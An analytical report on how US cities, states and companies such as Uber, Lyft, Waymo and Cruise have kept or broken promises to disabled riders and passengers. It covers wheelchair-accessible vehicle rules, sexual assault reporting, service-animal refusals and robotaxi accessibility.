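| June 2023 | over 5,700 | Vehicles in circulation |
| October 2024 | over 7,600 | Vehicles that made a trip that month |

In July 2025 the City of New York switched to counting every accessible vehicle with a licence in good standing, so later totals are not comparable with earlier ones.

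Waiting times improved more slowly. In June 2019, Uber served 74% of WAV requests in under 15 minutes and Lyft served 75%, both well above the first target. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's statement that about half of riders had waited longer than 15 minutes in May. The companies may have made a special effort in June because it was the only month that counted for the first assessment, or the commission may have calculated the May and June figures differently.

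City & State New York's *Ride-hailing companies getting better on accessibility* reported that from June to September 2020, Uber met both targets then in force every month, Lyft in two months and Via in one. Only Uber reached the 80% within 10 minutes that would become compulsory in 2021, and only in August. Performance in 2020 is hard to judge because the pandemic reduced traffic but also the number of drivers willing to work.

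In 2023, Lyft served 90.1% of wheelchair-accessible rides within 10 minutes and Uber served 88.4%, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2024). In 2024, Lyft rose to 92.4% and Uber slipped to 87.8%. Because both had comfortably exceeded the 80% requirement, the commission raised it to 90% from April 2025, a standard Uber would have missed in both years. Accessible for-hire trips also increased, from 272,068 in 2022 to over 635,000 in 2024, according to the City of New York's *Accessible NYC 2025 Report* (2025).

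New York Lawyers for the Public Interest returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Left Behind Across New York*, which found that Lyft riders waited 9 minutes for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle and 4.1 minutes for an ordinary car. On Uber, the waits were 4.3 and 2.3 minutes. THE CITY's *Only 7% of app rides are wheelchair-accessible* (2026) reported that only 7% of the city's nearly 106,000 for-hire vehicles were accessible. Stefan Henry, who uses a large powered wheelchair, told the outlet that the situation "honestly feels disrespectful".

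Wheelchair users still waited about twice as long as other riders, but on Uber the difference was 2 minutes, compared with 13 in the 2018 test. The group's comparison between WAVs and ordinary cars is probably more reliable than its individual wait times, which are hard to reconcile with other figures. The commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) puts the average wait for all Uber and Lyft trips in January at 5.4 minutes, more than twice the group's figure for an ordinary Uber. An average of 9 minutes for a Lyft WAV also seems high if 92% of them arrived within 10. Either Lyft's service had got worse since 2024 or the group and the city were timing different things.

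### What else changed in New York

Besides introducing the waiting-time rule, the city stopped issuing most new for-hire licences in August 2018, to limit congestion and protect drivers' pay. It made an exception for wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs), which gave anyone who wanted to put another car on the Uber or Lyft apps a strong reason to choose one. Of the 1,241 new licences the commission issued between February 2025 and January 2026, 1,206 were for WAVs.

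Elsewhere, the main obstacle to recruiting drivers is that wheelchair users request too few rides to repay the cost of a converted minivan. The exemption dealt with this in New York because the van also came with a valuable permit to carry other passengers. For-hire wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) made 18 million trips in 2023. In the twelve months to June of that year, there were about 358,000 wheelchair-accessible trips, according to the commission's *For-Hire Vehicle Annual Accessibility Report* (2023). Requests for a WAV therefore accounted for only about 2% of these vehicles' trips.

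The licence exemption probably explains most of the growth in the fleet. Uber and Lyft were already beating the waiting-time standard in the year to June 2023, yet the number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles grew by 43% that year and by almost 20% the next. Compliance alone would not have required so many. However, the commission credits both the exemption and the standard, and they started too close together to separate their effects cleanly.

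The exemption seems to have supplied the accessible vans, and the waiting-time rule made the companies send them to wheelchair users. Without that rule, even a large fleet might not have given wheelchair users rides, because drivers could have spent their whole day carrying passengers who don't need a ramp, and the companies would have had little reason to stop them.

The commission's *Green Rides Initiative* (2023) requires Uber and Lyft to send a rising share of all trips to vehicles that are either zero-emission or wheelchair-accessible. The required share was 15% in 2025 and 25% in 2026. The rule came too late to explain the earlier gains, but it gives both companies another reason to keep accessible vans busy.

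### The quota that small companies ignored

Small car services that had not joined the waiting-time scheme had to send a set share of their trips to wheelchair-accessible vehicles. These companies provided about 1% of for-hire trips in 2019. In the first six months the quota was 5%, and 34 of 156 companies met it. By the year to June 2023 it had risen to 25%, and 39 of 283 companies met it. Many of the others had sent no trips to accessible vehicles.

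These companies operated in the same city, under the same licence exemption and with an exact numerical target, but 86% of them missed it. Most are small firms that may have been unable to buy a van, so their failure doesn't show that Uber and Lyft would have failed too. Enforcement was also mild. In 2019 the commission promised corrective plans and "appropriate enforcement action", but four years later it was still planning to remind companies of their options. It also proposed reopening enrolment each year so companies could switch to the other scheme.

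The original 25% quota now looks like the wrong target for the large companies as well. In 2023, only 7% of all for-hire trips took place in wheelchair-accessible vehicles, yet close to nine in ten people who requested one got it within 10 minutes. This supports Uber and Lyft's argument that the share of trips was a poor measure of service. But they might not have accepted a demanding alternative if they had not faced the quota and its estimated billion-dollar cost.

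### Who paid for New York's vans

The city built up the for-hire fleet by requiring anyone who wanted one of the new licences to supply an accessible vehicle. Drivers and vehicle owners therefore paid much of the cost, and the city did not have to charge ride-hailing passengers. The cost to Uber and Lyft is less clear. Their estimate of more than $1 billion was for the 25% quota, which they avoided, not the waiting-time rule.

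A 2014 legal settlement required half of New York City's taxis to be accessible by 2020, and the city helped pay for them with a 30-cent surcharge on every taxi ride. Between July 2022 and May 2025, owners and drivers of accessible taxis received about $80 million. The fleet met the target in June 2025, five years late. Taxi ridership had fallen sharply, which reduced surcharge revenue, and the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) calculated that the surcharge fund would be insolvent by the end of the year.

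The commission proposed saving money by ending the contract for Accessible Dispatch, a city programme that let people order an accessible taxi through a single call centre. It noted that for-hire vehicles were already handling 55,000 of the 62,500 accessible rides requested each month, as Catalina Gonella reported in *NYC taxi riders with disabilities warn changes to city program may mean worse service* (2025). Fourteen advocacy groups objected, saying riders depended on the programme when Uber and Lyft had no van available. The city still replaced the single operator with several taxi apps, which people can reach through the old phone number. Wheelchair users now have more to lose if Uber's and Lyft's service gets worse.

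### California's fee on every trip

California relied on money more than on fixed targets. Under the Access for All Act of 2018, the state's Public Utilities Commission collects a per-trip fee from ride-hailing companies and uses it to expand service with wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs). Companies can offset the fee with their own spending on WAVs, and their response times are supposed to improve each quarter. Money they don't claim back can go to other transport providers, but many hesitated to apply because they had to compete again each year, file extensive reports and accept an unpredictable budget.

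The regulator's first review, as summarised by the National Council on Disability, covers the third quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2023. Over that time, the number of counties with WAV service on ride-hailing apps rose from 14 to 22, out of 58 in the state. The original 14 counties are home to 1.5 million people with disabilities that affect walking, and the eight new ones add almost 190,000, an increase of only about 13%.

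Completed WAV trips rose from 8,794 in the first of those quarters to 18,803 in the last. Lyft's trips grew from almost 1,000 to about 5,800. If the two companies provided nearly all the trips, Uber's grew from roughly 7,800 to 13,000. But Uber provided 70% more trips in the last quarter than in any other, so until then it had never provided more than about 7,700 a quarter, which is no higher than where it started. The pandemic accounts for some of the delay, and one good quarter is too little to show a lasting improvement.

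Waits for WAVs remained longer than for ordinary cars:

| Extra wait for a WAV | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 11 min | 10 min | 8 min |
| Los Angeles County | 12 min | 8 min | 15 min |

San Francisco improved a little each time, while the gap in Los Angeles ended up larger than it started. Lyft's wheelchair-accessible vehicles arrived eight minutes faster in both places in the second quarter of 2023 than in the first, which would remove much of the gap if it lasted.

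The state's complaint data are of little help in judging the service. Uber and Lyft reported 997 complaints over the period and classified 832 of them as "other". The form had no category for lateness, which riders elsewhere complained about most often in court and in public comments. It had a category for stranded passengers, but the companies reported no figure for it.

New York City's for-hire companies completed about 90,000 wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) trips in an average quarter in the year to June 2023, nearly five times as many as all of California in its best quarter. New York is much denser, which makes it easier to keep a van near potential riders, but California has more than four times as many people. California reimbursed companies for whatever WAV service they chose to pay for, whereas New York required them to serve a set share of all WAV requests within a set time.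 However, California's approach reached some counties where a ten-minute standard would probably have been unrealistic.

Lawmakers had set the programme to expire in 2026. In its review, the regulator asked them to renew it, warning that thousands of customers could otherwise lose some or all of their service. The regulator also recommended extending the requirements to robotaxis, which did not have to collect the fee. As of July 2025, the National Council on Disability still described the programme as due to end.

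### Philadelphia, Chicago and Portland

A 2016 state law required ride-hailing companies in Philadelphia to have a combined total of at least 70 wheelchair-accessible vehicles available by the end of June 2017. The Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates the companies there, could require ten more each year until 2022 if they were not improving the availability of accessible transport. The authority told the National Council on Disability that the companies had exceeded 70 every year and had 97 in fiscal 2024, and that it had never had to enforce the requirement.

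But the law did not define "available". The authority testified in 2019 that a driver could work one day a month and still count, and that the law set no limit on how long a passenger might wait. The authority also did not know how many WAV trips the companies provided, how long riders waited or how many complaints the companies received. Disabled residents repeatedly told the authority that the service took too long to come or did not come at all.

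Complaints to the authority have since become rare, and in 2024 it received none. The service may now be good, or dissatisfied riders may be complaining to Uber or Lyft instead, or may have stopped using the apps. The companies clearly kept the promise that the law made measurable, but nobody can tell from the public record whether riders got the service the law was meant to secure.

Chicago first tried agreements, approving plans in 2017 for Uber to increase its wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) from a self-reported 40 to 53 and for Lyft to work with 18 accessible taxis. A local disability organisation criticised the plans for not promising any minimum hours and doubted that Lyft's went beyond what a 2014 ordinance already required. In 2019 the city began paying companies $15 for each WAV trip that met its conditions, and it later doubled the payment to $30.

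WAV trips on the apps in Chicago tripled from 9,638 in 2017 to 29,035 in 2018, before the payments began, and rose another 24% to 35,952 in 2019. The pandemic then cut them to 25,368 in 2020, and there were 20,252 in the first eight months of 2021, a rate of about 30,000 a year. The payments therefore probably don't explain most of the growth. The 2017 plans are a more likely cause despite their modest numbers, although riders may also have been discovering the service. These figures count only trips, so they don't show how many requests failed.

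Portland, Oregon, requires companies to provide WAVs within a reasonable time. Its ordinance treats a wait of more than 30 minutes as unreasonable unless the company can show otherwise. Companies can't charge WAV passengers more than others or apply surge prices to them, and a fee on for-hire rides helps cover the extra cost of the service.

The National Council on Disability describes a study comparing UberWAV in Portland with UberX, the standard service. UberX was available 99.9% of the time, while UberWAV was available 62% of the time, and 58% when demand was high. The average estimated wait was 4.1 minutes for UberX and 19 minutes for UberWAV. A 19-minute wait is well within Portland's limit, so a company could comply while making wheelchair users wait almost five times as long as UberX riders. A more serious problem is that often no van was available at all. Under New York's rule, a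 request made at those times would count as a failure unless the rider cancelled it early.

### Where states do not let cities decide

Most American cities have no such rule, and many can't adopt one. All states passed laws on ride-hailing between 2014 and 2022, and the companies lobbied for provisions that limited or barred local regulation, which is known as pre-emption. A 2018 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and policy, found that states commonly set a much weaker duty instead. A company that can't provide a WAV must refer the rider to another provider "if available", so it doesn't have to do anything in a town with no accessible taxis.

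New York State shows the difference this can make. Its ride-hailing law doesn't require WAVs, but it exempts New York City, which was therefore free to write its own rules. The city now has thousands of accessible for-hire vehicles. Lyft runs the same app in neighbouring Westchester, where the plaintiffs in Lowell lost their case, but offers no WAVs there. Westchester's lower population density would make the service slower and more expensive, but it can't explain why Lyft offers none anywhere in the county.

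The boundary is the best evidence that rules caused much of the gain in New York. Before 2019, the city had the density and the customers but almost no accessible vans. Pre-emption only partly explains why other places lack them. Nearly all the local ordinances that require WAVs are in large or dense cities, and Pennsylvania, like New York, made special arrangements only for its biggest city. A small town that was free to require WAVs would still have to find someone to pay for vans that might carry only a few riders a day.

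Legislators have proposed ways to widen coverage. In December 2026 the Council of the District of Columbia held its first vote on a bill to reform for-hire transport, and disability organisations welcomed the vote (Davidson, 2026, *AAPD and DREDF Welcome D.C. Council’s First Vote on For-Hire Transportation Accessibility*). New York state senator Siela Bynoe has backed a bill to find out how many people outside New York City depend on wheelchairs and how many accessible vehicles serve them. The bill would also examine grants and tax incentives for taxi owners and drivers, according to her article *No one with a disability should get left at the curb*.

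A Minnesota bill introduced in 2024 went further, proposing a 15-cent surcharge on every ride in the state that was not wheelchair-accessible. Companies would also have had to report each year how many WAV requests they received, filled and denied. The sponsors expected the surcharge to raise at least $850,000 a year to help drivers buy and maintain vans. At about $25,000 per conversion, that would pay to convert 34 minivans a year if drivers already owned them and none of the money went to maintenance.

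## Uber's promises about passenger safety and service animals

Many wheelchair users cannot get a ride because nobody has paid for a wheelchair-accessible van. Safe rides and rides with guide dogs don't require a special vehicle, but they do depend on drivers behaving properly. Uber classifies its drivers as independent contractors and supervises them lightly. It also receives most of the complaints about them, so it holds most of the data on whether it kept its promises.

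### The Safe Rides Fee

In April 2014 Uber began adding a "Safe Rides Fee" of about a dollar to UberX trips in the United States. It told passengers that the money supported "industry-leading" background checks, driver safety education and other safety work.

The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber in December 2014. They argued that its background checks could not be the best in the industry because it did not take drivers' fingerprints, and that its searches had missed people with serious convictions. Uber settled in April 2016 for $10 million and agreed to pay another $15 million if it broke the terms within two years. Passengers brought a separate class action over the fee and the advertising. Uber eventually agreed to pay $32.5 million and rename the fee a booking fee. The class had more than 20 million members, so each member's share was roughly $1.50.

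Neither settlement established how Uber had used the fee. In *Super Pumped* (2019), a history of the company, New York Times reporter Mike Isaac wrote that Uber had devised the fee mainly to increase its margin on each trip and never set the money aside for safety. He put the revenue at nearly half a billion dollars, more than ten times the cost of the two settlements. Passengers could not check how the money was spent because Uber collected it as ordinary income. New York's taxi surcharge, by contrast, went into a fund whose balance the regulator published, so the public could see when it was running out.

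The settlements restricted what Uber could say about its background checks more than how it ran them. *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that The New York Times was still reporting problems with the checks in December 2025. Uber adopted a stricter process in June 2026, according to Moon's *Uber expands US driver background checks after sexual assault lawsuits* (2026).

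### Uber's own count of assaults

Uber announced in 2018 that it would publish data on serious safety incidents, and released its first report in December 2019. According to KQED, it said it would update the figures every two years. The second report came out in June 2022 and the third in August 2024, so Uber kept this promise, though each update was a few months late. Few other companies have published anything similar.

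The reports cover sexual assaults, fatal physical assaults and deaths in crashes, but not nonfatal injuries, which are much more numerous. Uber sorts sexual misconduct into 21 categories and gives figures for the five most serious. According to CBS News, these range from unwanted kissing of a "non-sexual body part" to rape. The victims include drivers, who reported nearly as many of the incidents in the first edition as passengers did, according to Fortune (2019).

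The table combines yearly figures from DW's *Uber*, the 2019–20 figures from CBS News, and the 2021–22 count from *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable* (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026). The number of trips for 2021–22 comes from Uber. The last column shows reports divided by trips.

| Period | US trips | Reports in the five categories | Reports per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
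| 2017 | 1.0 billion | 2,936 | 2.9 |
| 2018 | 1.3 billion | 3,045 | 2.3 |
| 2019–20 | 2.1 billion | 3,824 | 1.8 |
| 2021–22 | 1.8 billion | 2,717 | 1.5 |

From 2017 to 2018, the rate of reported assaults per trip fell by about 20%, but 109 more people reported an assault because the number of trips grew by 30%. Uber put the fall in the rate at 16%, apparently because it averaged the rates of the five categories instead of adding up the reports.

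A passenger deciding whether to take a ride needs the rate, while anyone who wants to know how much harm happens on Uber trips, or how many people need help afterwards, needs the total.

In 2021–22, Uber received 55% fewer reports of sexual assault than in 2017–18, on about 22% fewer trips. The pandemic may explain some of the improvement, because it closed bars for long periods and assaults are concentrated late at night and near bars. But the rate per trip was already falling before the pandemic, and Uber had introduced several safety features in the meantime. In 2021, Uber and Lyft also set up a shared database of drivers whom either company had removed over sexual assault and other crimes.

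Uber's sexual assault figures depend heavily on how the company counts incidents. Business Insider's *Uber says it's had 'fewer than 170 complaints' of sexual assaults* quotes the company as finding 170 "legitimate" claims between December 2012 and August 2015, or one in every 3.3 million trips. Uber's first safety report implies one in about 340,000 for 2017. The tenfold difference probably reflects a more thorough search for incidents, using categories Uber had developed with outside experts, rather than a rise in danger over two years.

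### The 400,000 reports in court records

In August 2025, the New York Times article *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025) cited sealed court records showing that 400,181 US trips from 2017 to 2022 had led to reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct, about one every eight minutes. Uber's three safety reports had disclosed 12,522 for the same years.

The 400,181 reports cover all kinds of sexual misconduct, but the 12,522 that Uber published cover only the five most serious categories. Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, told Steel that about 75% of the 400,181 were "less serious", such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance. That leaves about 100,000 reports that Uber did not class as less serious. If those include all 12,522 published reports, Uber left out about 87,500 of them, or seven for every one it published. The unpublished categories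 included masturbation and threats of sexual violence.

Uber had also audited the reports it published, but not most of the reports it didn't publish. Nilles (2025), in *Uber's record on safety is clear*, wrote that auditing removes mistakes and false reports from people seeking refunds. Outside experts checked how well Uber staff sorted reports into categories, but two of the three checkers had helped design those categories (RALIANCE, 2019). Such a check can show whether staff labelled a report correctly, but not how many reports were in categories Uber chose not to publish.

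Both numbers count reported incidents, and Uber takes no position on whether any of them happened. Uber (2019) quotes an outside adviser as saying the company deliberately accepted every report "at face value". Some reports are presumably false, but Uber employees acknowledged internally that passengers probably underreport incidents, out of shame or because the driver knows where they live. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than either count.

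Nilles replied that Uber had not hidden anything. She wrote that it published the five categories it could classify most consistently, and that all the reports together came to 0.006% of 6.3 billion trips. She put the "most serious" reports at one in 5 million trips. That must be a narrower group than the five published categories, whose 12,522 reports in 6.3 billion trips come to about one in 500,000. The rate fits rape alone, which passengers and drivers reported 247 times in 2019 and 141 times in 2020.

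The argument that lesser categories are too subjective to publish is partly reasonable, since staff can easily disagree about what counts as flirting. It is weaker for masturbation or explicit threats. GAO found that one of the two large ride-hailing companies had published a count of 75,693 reports for its other types of sexual assault and misconduct in 2021 and 2022, about 17 times the number of serious reports from both companies combined. A company can therefore publish these counts with a warning about their quality.

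Uber also decided not to publish the times and days when assaults were most common. One internal presentation warned that publishing them could have "serious business implications", including fewer users at peak times. Nilles gave a different reason, that frightened passengers might drive drunk or walk home instead. Some probably would, but drunk passengers leaving a bar at one in the morning are among those who most need a warning, and an average over all trips is a poor measure of their risk.

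### Cameras, matching and the contractor model

According to Steel, soon after Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017, he outlined a plan for cheap cameras that would record every trip by default. Employees found the plan feasible and likely to reduce misconduct. Uber chose not to require the cameras, largely because giving contractors mandatory equipment could make them look like employees under the law. Nilles said privacy and practical difficulties had mattered as much as the drivers' legal status. Drivers can choose to record video.

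Uber adopted a system that scores possible pairings of driver and passenger by risk. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, it predicted 15% of sexual assaults on basic Uber rides. The company had introduced it nationwide by 2022, and Nilles credits it with reducing the rate of assault and misconduct reports by 10%. However, Uber acknowledged in a 2024 internal document that it was still sending out trips the system had marked as high-risk. Since most such trips end without incident, blocking all of them would strand many passengers. Uber could have warned passengers or offered them another driver, though this would have made the service somewhat slower.

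Uber moved more slowly on letting women request women drivers. It introduced a version of this option in Saudi Arabia in 2019 and found that pairing women passengers with women drivers made rides much safer, but held it back in the United States because of possible discrimination suits and political backlash. It planned a US trial for November 2024, postponed it after the presidential election, and announced a new one in July 2025.

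According to Steel, reports of serious sexual assault rose from 2023 to 2024. Uber acknowledges that the number has grown with ridership, but expects the rate from 2023 onwards to be lower than in 2017. The 2021–22 rate was about half the 2017 rate, so the rate could almost double from there and still meet Uber's expectation.

Uber's claim to be one of the safest ways to travel may be right, but no available data can establish it. As of June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no company figures on assaults for 2023 to 2025, and three ride-hailing companies declined to give it unpublished data. No federal rule requires anyone to collect such data. GAO found 424 ride-hailing and taxi assaults in Los Angeles police records from 2021 to 2023, but many victims never go to the police. One national taxi company reported three verified sexual assaults in five years to GAO, but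 that figure can't be compared with Uber's thousands of reports without knowing how many trips the taxi company provided and what counted as verified.

California's regulator could have filled part of the gap. It voted in August 2025 to release safety data on Uber and Lyft but had not done so by June 2026 (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn’t*). In October a San Francisco transport official renewed the city's request for data on collisions and assaults (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

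The 400,181 figure became public because Uber kept another promise. In 2018 it stopped forcing people with individual sexual misconduct claims into private arbitration. Thousands of passengers then sued in open court, and the company had to hand over its records.

### What juries decided

By April 2026, Uber faced more than 3,300 lawsuits in federal court over alleged sexual assault by drivers, according to Reuters' *Uber faces second driver sexual assault trial following $8.5 million verdict* (2026). Courts try a few test cases first so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth.

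| Date | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California state court | Uber negligent, but not liable |
| February 2026 | Federal court, Arizona | $8.5 million for a passenger who said her driver raped her |
| April 2026 | Federal court, North Carolina | $5,000 for a passenger whose driver grabbed her thigh |
| Scheduled for September 2026 | Next federal test case | Uber settled with a Texas woman just before opening statements |

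Claims Journal (2025) reported that the jury in the first trial found Uber's safety measures negligent but did not think the negligence was a substantial factor in the woman's harm. The Arizona jury, by contrast, rejected the claims that Uber was negligent or had defective safety systems, but held it liable because the driver was its "apparent agent", someone passengers could reasonably take to be acting for Uber. A spokesman said the verdict showed that the company had "acted responsibly", and Uber planned to appeal.

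In a North Carolina case, Judge Charles Breyer ruled before the verdict that Uber was a common carrier, a business that transports the public and is responsible under that state's law for what its drivers do to passengers. The jury therefore only had to decide whether the incident had happened. *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver's creepy behavior* (McAvoy, 2026) quotes a plaintiff's lawyer as saying that Uber had picked this case for trial because it expected to win. Uber said that the small award should bring the litigation "back to reality" and that it had strong grounds for appeal.

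Uber lost both federal verdicts because of its relationship with its drivers, and neither jury had to find that it had broken a safety promise. But its promises still mattered, because Breyer relied partly on Uber's advertising and its control over passenger safety when he ruled that it was a common carrier. Florida and Texas exempt ride-hailing companies from common-carrier liability. Elsewhere, a company could respond to his ruling by supervising drivers better or by promising less.

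The two awards are too far apart to predict the total cost. Uber would owe about $16.5 million if all 3,300 cases ended like the one in North Carolina, and about $28 billion if they all ended like the one in Arizona. The Texas woman's case could have narrowed that range, but it settled before trial, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

Passengers with other kinds of claims may still have to use arbitration, but they can win there too. In September 2026, the parents of a 23-year-old woman won $40 million after a vehicle killed her on a California highway where her Uber driver had pulled over. The arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it is only a technology platform, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026).

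Shareholders have also sued Uber. Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem* describes a suit in which three pension funds allege that Uber's leaders played down the number of sexual assault reports to earn bonuses linked to safety. No court has yet ruled on that claim. If it is true, the safety figures affected the pay of the people who decided what to publish.

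### Guide dogs and the 2016 settlement

Guide dogs and folding wheelchairs fit in almost any car, and the ADA prohibits transport companies from refusing passengers because of either. The shortage of wheelchair-accessible vehicles therefore doesn't excuse these refusals. Carrying these passengers requires little from a driver beyond some extra time and, with guide dogs, cleaning up hair.

The National Federation of the Blind sued Uber in 2014 over drivers who refused people with guide dogs. In a nationwide settlement in 2016, Uber agreed to tell drivers about their legal duty to carry service animals and make them confirm that they understood it. Uber would remove a driver if it found that the driver had knowingly refused a rider because of a service animal, even once. It would also remove drivers who received repeated plausible complaints, even if they denied any such intent. The Federation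 would send test riders over several years, and an outside monitor would follow Uber's compliance.

These terms are far more specific than an aspiration to serve everyone, and they include a penalty for drivers. But the single-refusal rule depends on Uber's own finding about what the driver knew. A driver can say that he didn't see the passenger, or that he is allergic to dogs, which is not a legal excuse but may make his intent harder to determine. Uber also loses a worker when it removes a driver, so it has some reason to believe him.

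A later arbitration suggests this weakness mattered. In 2021 an arbitrator awarded $1.1 million, including legal costs, to Lisa Irving, a blind woman from the San Francisco area whom Uber drivers had refused or harassed on 14 trips. The arbitrator found that Uber's investigators had sometimes coached drivers to give non-discriminatory reasons for refusing a ride. One rider's case cannot show how often this happened, but Irving had complained repeatedly, so Uber had many chances to enforce its policy.

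In October 2024, blind riders and their supporters protested outside Uber's San Francisco offices over continued refusals (Disability Scoop, *Uber Sued By Justice Department For Disability Discrimination*, 2025). Members of the National Federation of the Blind had also kept sending complaints to the companies and the Justice Department (National Federation of the Blind, *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*). The complaints prove that refusals continued, but the settlement may still have had some effect, because refusals may have become rarer per trip while the number of blind people using the app grew.

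### The Justice Department's lawsuits

The Justice Department first sued Uber in November 2021, over fees for passengers who took more than a couple of minutes to board. Blind riders who needed time to find the car, and riders who needed time to fold a wheelchair, were paying extra because of their disability. Uber settled in July 2022 and agreed to waive the fees for disabled riders who needed more time. It paid more than $2 million to tens of thousands of riders, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sued by DOJ Over Passenger Disability Discrimination* (2025), which dates the settlement to 2021. Uber could keep most of that promise by changing its billing system, but to stop drivers from refusing rides, it has to change how they behave.

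In September 2025 the department sued again, this time alleging that Uber and its drivers "routinely refuse to serve" people with service animals or folding wheelchairs, charge unlawful cleaning and other fees, and deny reasonable requests. *DOJ's Lawsuit Against Uber Illustrates the Limits of Tech Innovation for Accessibility* (Aboulafia, 2025) describes three of the riders involved. Michael May, who is blind, said drivers had refused him several times because of his guide dog. Kingsly Joseph said drivers routinely refused him because of his manual wheelchair. Elizabeth Lawrence, who has a prosthetic leg, said she was not allowed to sit in the front seat when she needed to.

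The Justice Department (2025) is seeking $125 million for affected riders, a civil penalty, and a court order requiring Uber to change its policies and train staff and drivers. Uber had already accepted some form of training and a duty to serve these riders in 2016, but this time the federal government would enforce them.

Uber denied the allegations and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued, as it had in the wheelchair lawsuits, that the ADA's section on private transport does not cover it. The court refused on 5 March 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* The ruling let the case go ahead but did not decide whether Uber had discriminated against anyone.

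The case still appeared to be open on 9 November 2026, when the Justice Department filed a similar suit against Lyft. The department is seeking $53 million for disabled people who complained to Lyft or to the government (Justice Department, 2026). Among other things, it accuses Lyft of charging cancellation fees to riders its drivers had unlawfully refused to carry.

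## Robotaxi companies' promises to disabled riders

Self-driving cars could spare disabled riders problems such as drivers refusing guide dogs, and Google made this kind of benefit part of its early case for the technology. In 2012 it invited Steve Mahan, a blind man who had run the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center, to be the first outside passenger in one of its cars, with a safety driver on board. In 2015 he became the first passenger to ride in one on public roads without a safety driver (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people*). Google's project later became Waymo, now the largest robotaxi company in the United States.

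Mahan's rides were demonstrations and did not commit Google to anything. As the companies got closer to carrying the public, they made broader statements. In October 2022 Waymo launched an Accessibility Network of 13 organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind and the United Spinal Association, and said it would help make its rollout "inclusive and equitable". Aurora, which mainly develops self-driving trucks, promised on its website that "everyone will be able to more easily get where they need to go". Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the National Council on Disability that it was dedicated to making its service accessible for everyone through future generations of vehicles.

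These are aspirations with no numbers or dates. Waymo made a more specific claim in 2024, when it announced that it was "open to everyone" in San Francisco and Los Angeles, because this described the present. Taken literally, the claim was untrue for people who have to stay in their wheelchairs, since Waymo had no wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) in its driverless fleet and none in development. Waymo probably meant that it had dropped its waiting list.

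### What blind riders got

Waymo's app gives blind passengers walking directions to the car and, after the ride, to their destination. They can also make the car honk or play a melody to find it by ear. Another setting has the car spend extra time circling the block so that the passenger doesn't have to cross the street. Deaf passengers can contact support by text chat instead of by phone. The National Federation of the Blind and San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired helped recruit people to test the walking directions, so at least some of the promised consultation led to a product.

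Claire Stanley, a director of advocacy at the American Council of the Blind, told a hearing in Washington in July 2026 that she "experienced freedom" on her first robotaxi ride, in Phoenix. She had lost count of the drivers who had turned her away because of her guide dog. Olivia Norman, who also uses a guide dog, estimated that Uber and Lyft drivers refused her about half the time.

Stanley was speaking in favour of a bill to allow robotaxis, and people who testify are not a random sample. But Kagan-Kans cites an online survey from 2023 and 2024 which found that 73% of ride-hailing users with guide dogs had experienced dropped trips, as had nearly half of those with canes or sighted guides. These figures show that the problem robotaxis remove is common, but they don't confirm Norman's estimate because they are shares of people, not of trips.

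The American Foundation for the Blind reported in June 2026 that 47% of blind and low-vision people in its survey considered the development of autonomous vehicles "extremely important", compared with 12% of sighted people. But only 49% of the blind and low-vision people who had ridden in one called the ride fully accessible, compared with 75% of riders without disabilities.

The 26-point gap is a poor result for blind riders, the group Google put in the passenger seat first. The gap may not be very precise, because robotaxis run in few cities and probably few blind people have tried one. If only 50 blind riders had answered, the 49% could be off by about 14 points in either direction. The two groups also judge different things, since sighted riders rarely have to find a quiet car by sound.

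"Fully accessible" is also a demanding standard. A blind rider who spends ten minutes looking for the car might say the service falls short of it and still prefer the service to an Uber driver who leaves without them. A helpful human driver can call out or walk over to a passenger, and Waymo's melody and walking directions are an imperfect substitute.

### Cruise's accessible vehicle

Wheelchair users who can move into a car seat and fold their chair may be able to use a Waymo, but the rear door opening on Waymo's Jaguar is small, and someone has to stow the chair. Many powered wheelchairs don't fold, and many of their users can't sit in an ordinary seat.

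Cruise, a robotaxi company in which General Motors (GM) bought a majority stake in 2016, came closest to building a driverless car for wheelchair users. In 2020 GM introduced the Cruise Origin, which had no steering wheel. Over three years, Cruise and GM developed an accessible version with a retractable ramp, extra room inside and floor clamps for wheelchairs. They worked with BraunAbility, which converts vans for wheelchair users, and Q'Straint, which specialises in securing wheelchairs. Cruise showed a working prototype in San Francisco in 2023 and aimed to start a pilot with a handful of users in 2024.

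US vehicle safety standards are written for cars with controls for a human driver, so GM needed an exemption to put the Origin on the road. It applied to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2022. When NHTSA asked technical questions the next year, GM emphasised the car's accessible design and its tests with wheelchair users. In October 2023, a different model of Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise cut back its operations.

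GM stopped its plans to produce the Origin in mid-2024. According to the National Council on Disability, GM blamed the two-year wait for NHTSA to rule on its exemption application and the legal limit on how many exempted vehicles it could sell each year. It withdrew the application that December. The explanation is plausible, since NHTSA had still not decided, but the collision probably mattered too. Neither reason had much to do with wheelchairs, but the accessible version depended on the success of the standard Origin, so when GM gave up the Origin, disabled riders lost a vehicle that already existed as a prototype.

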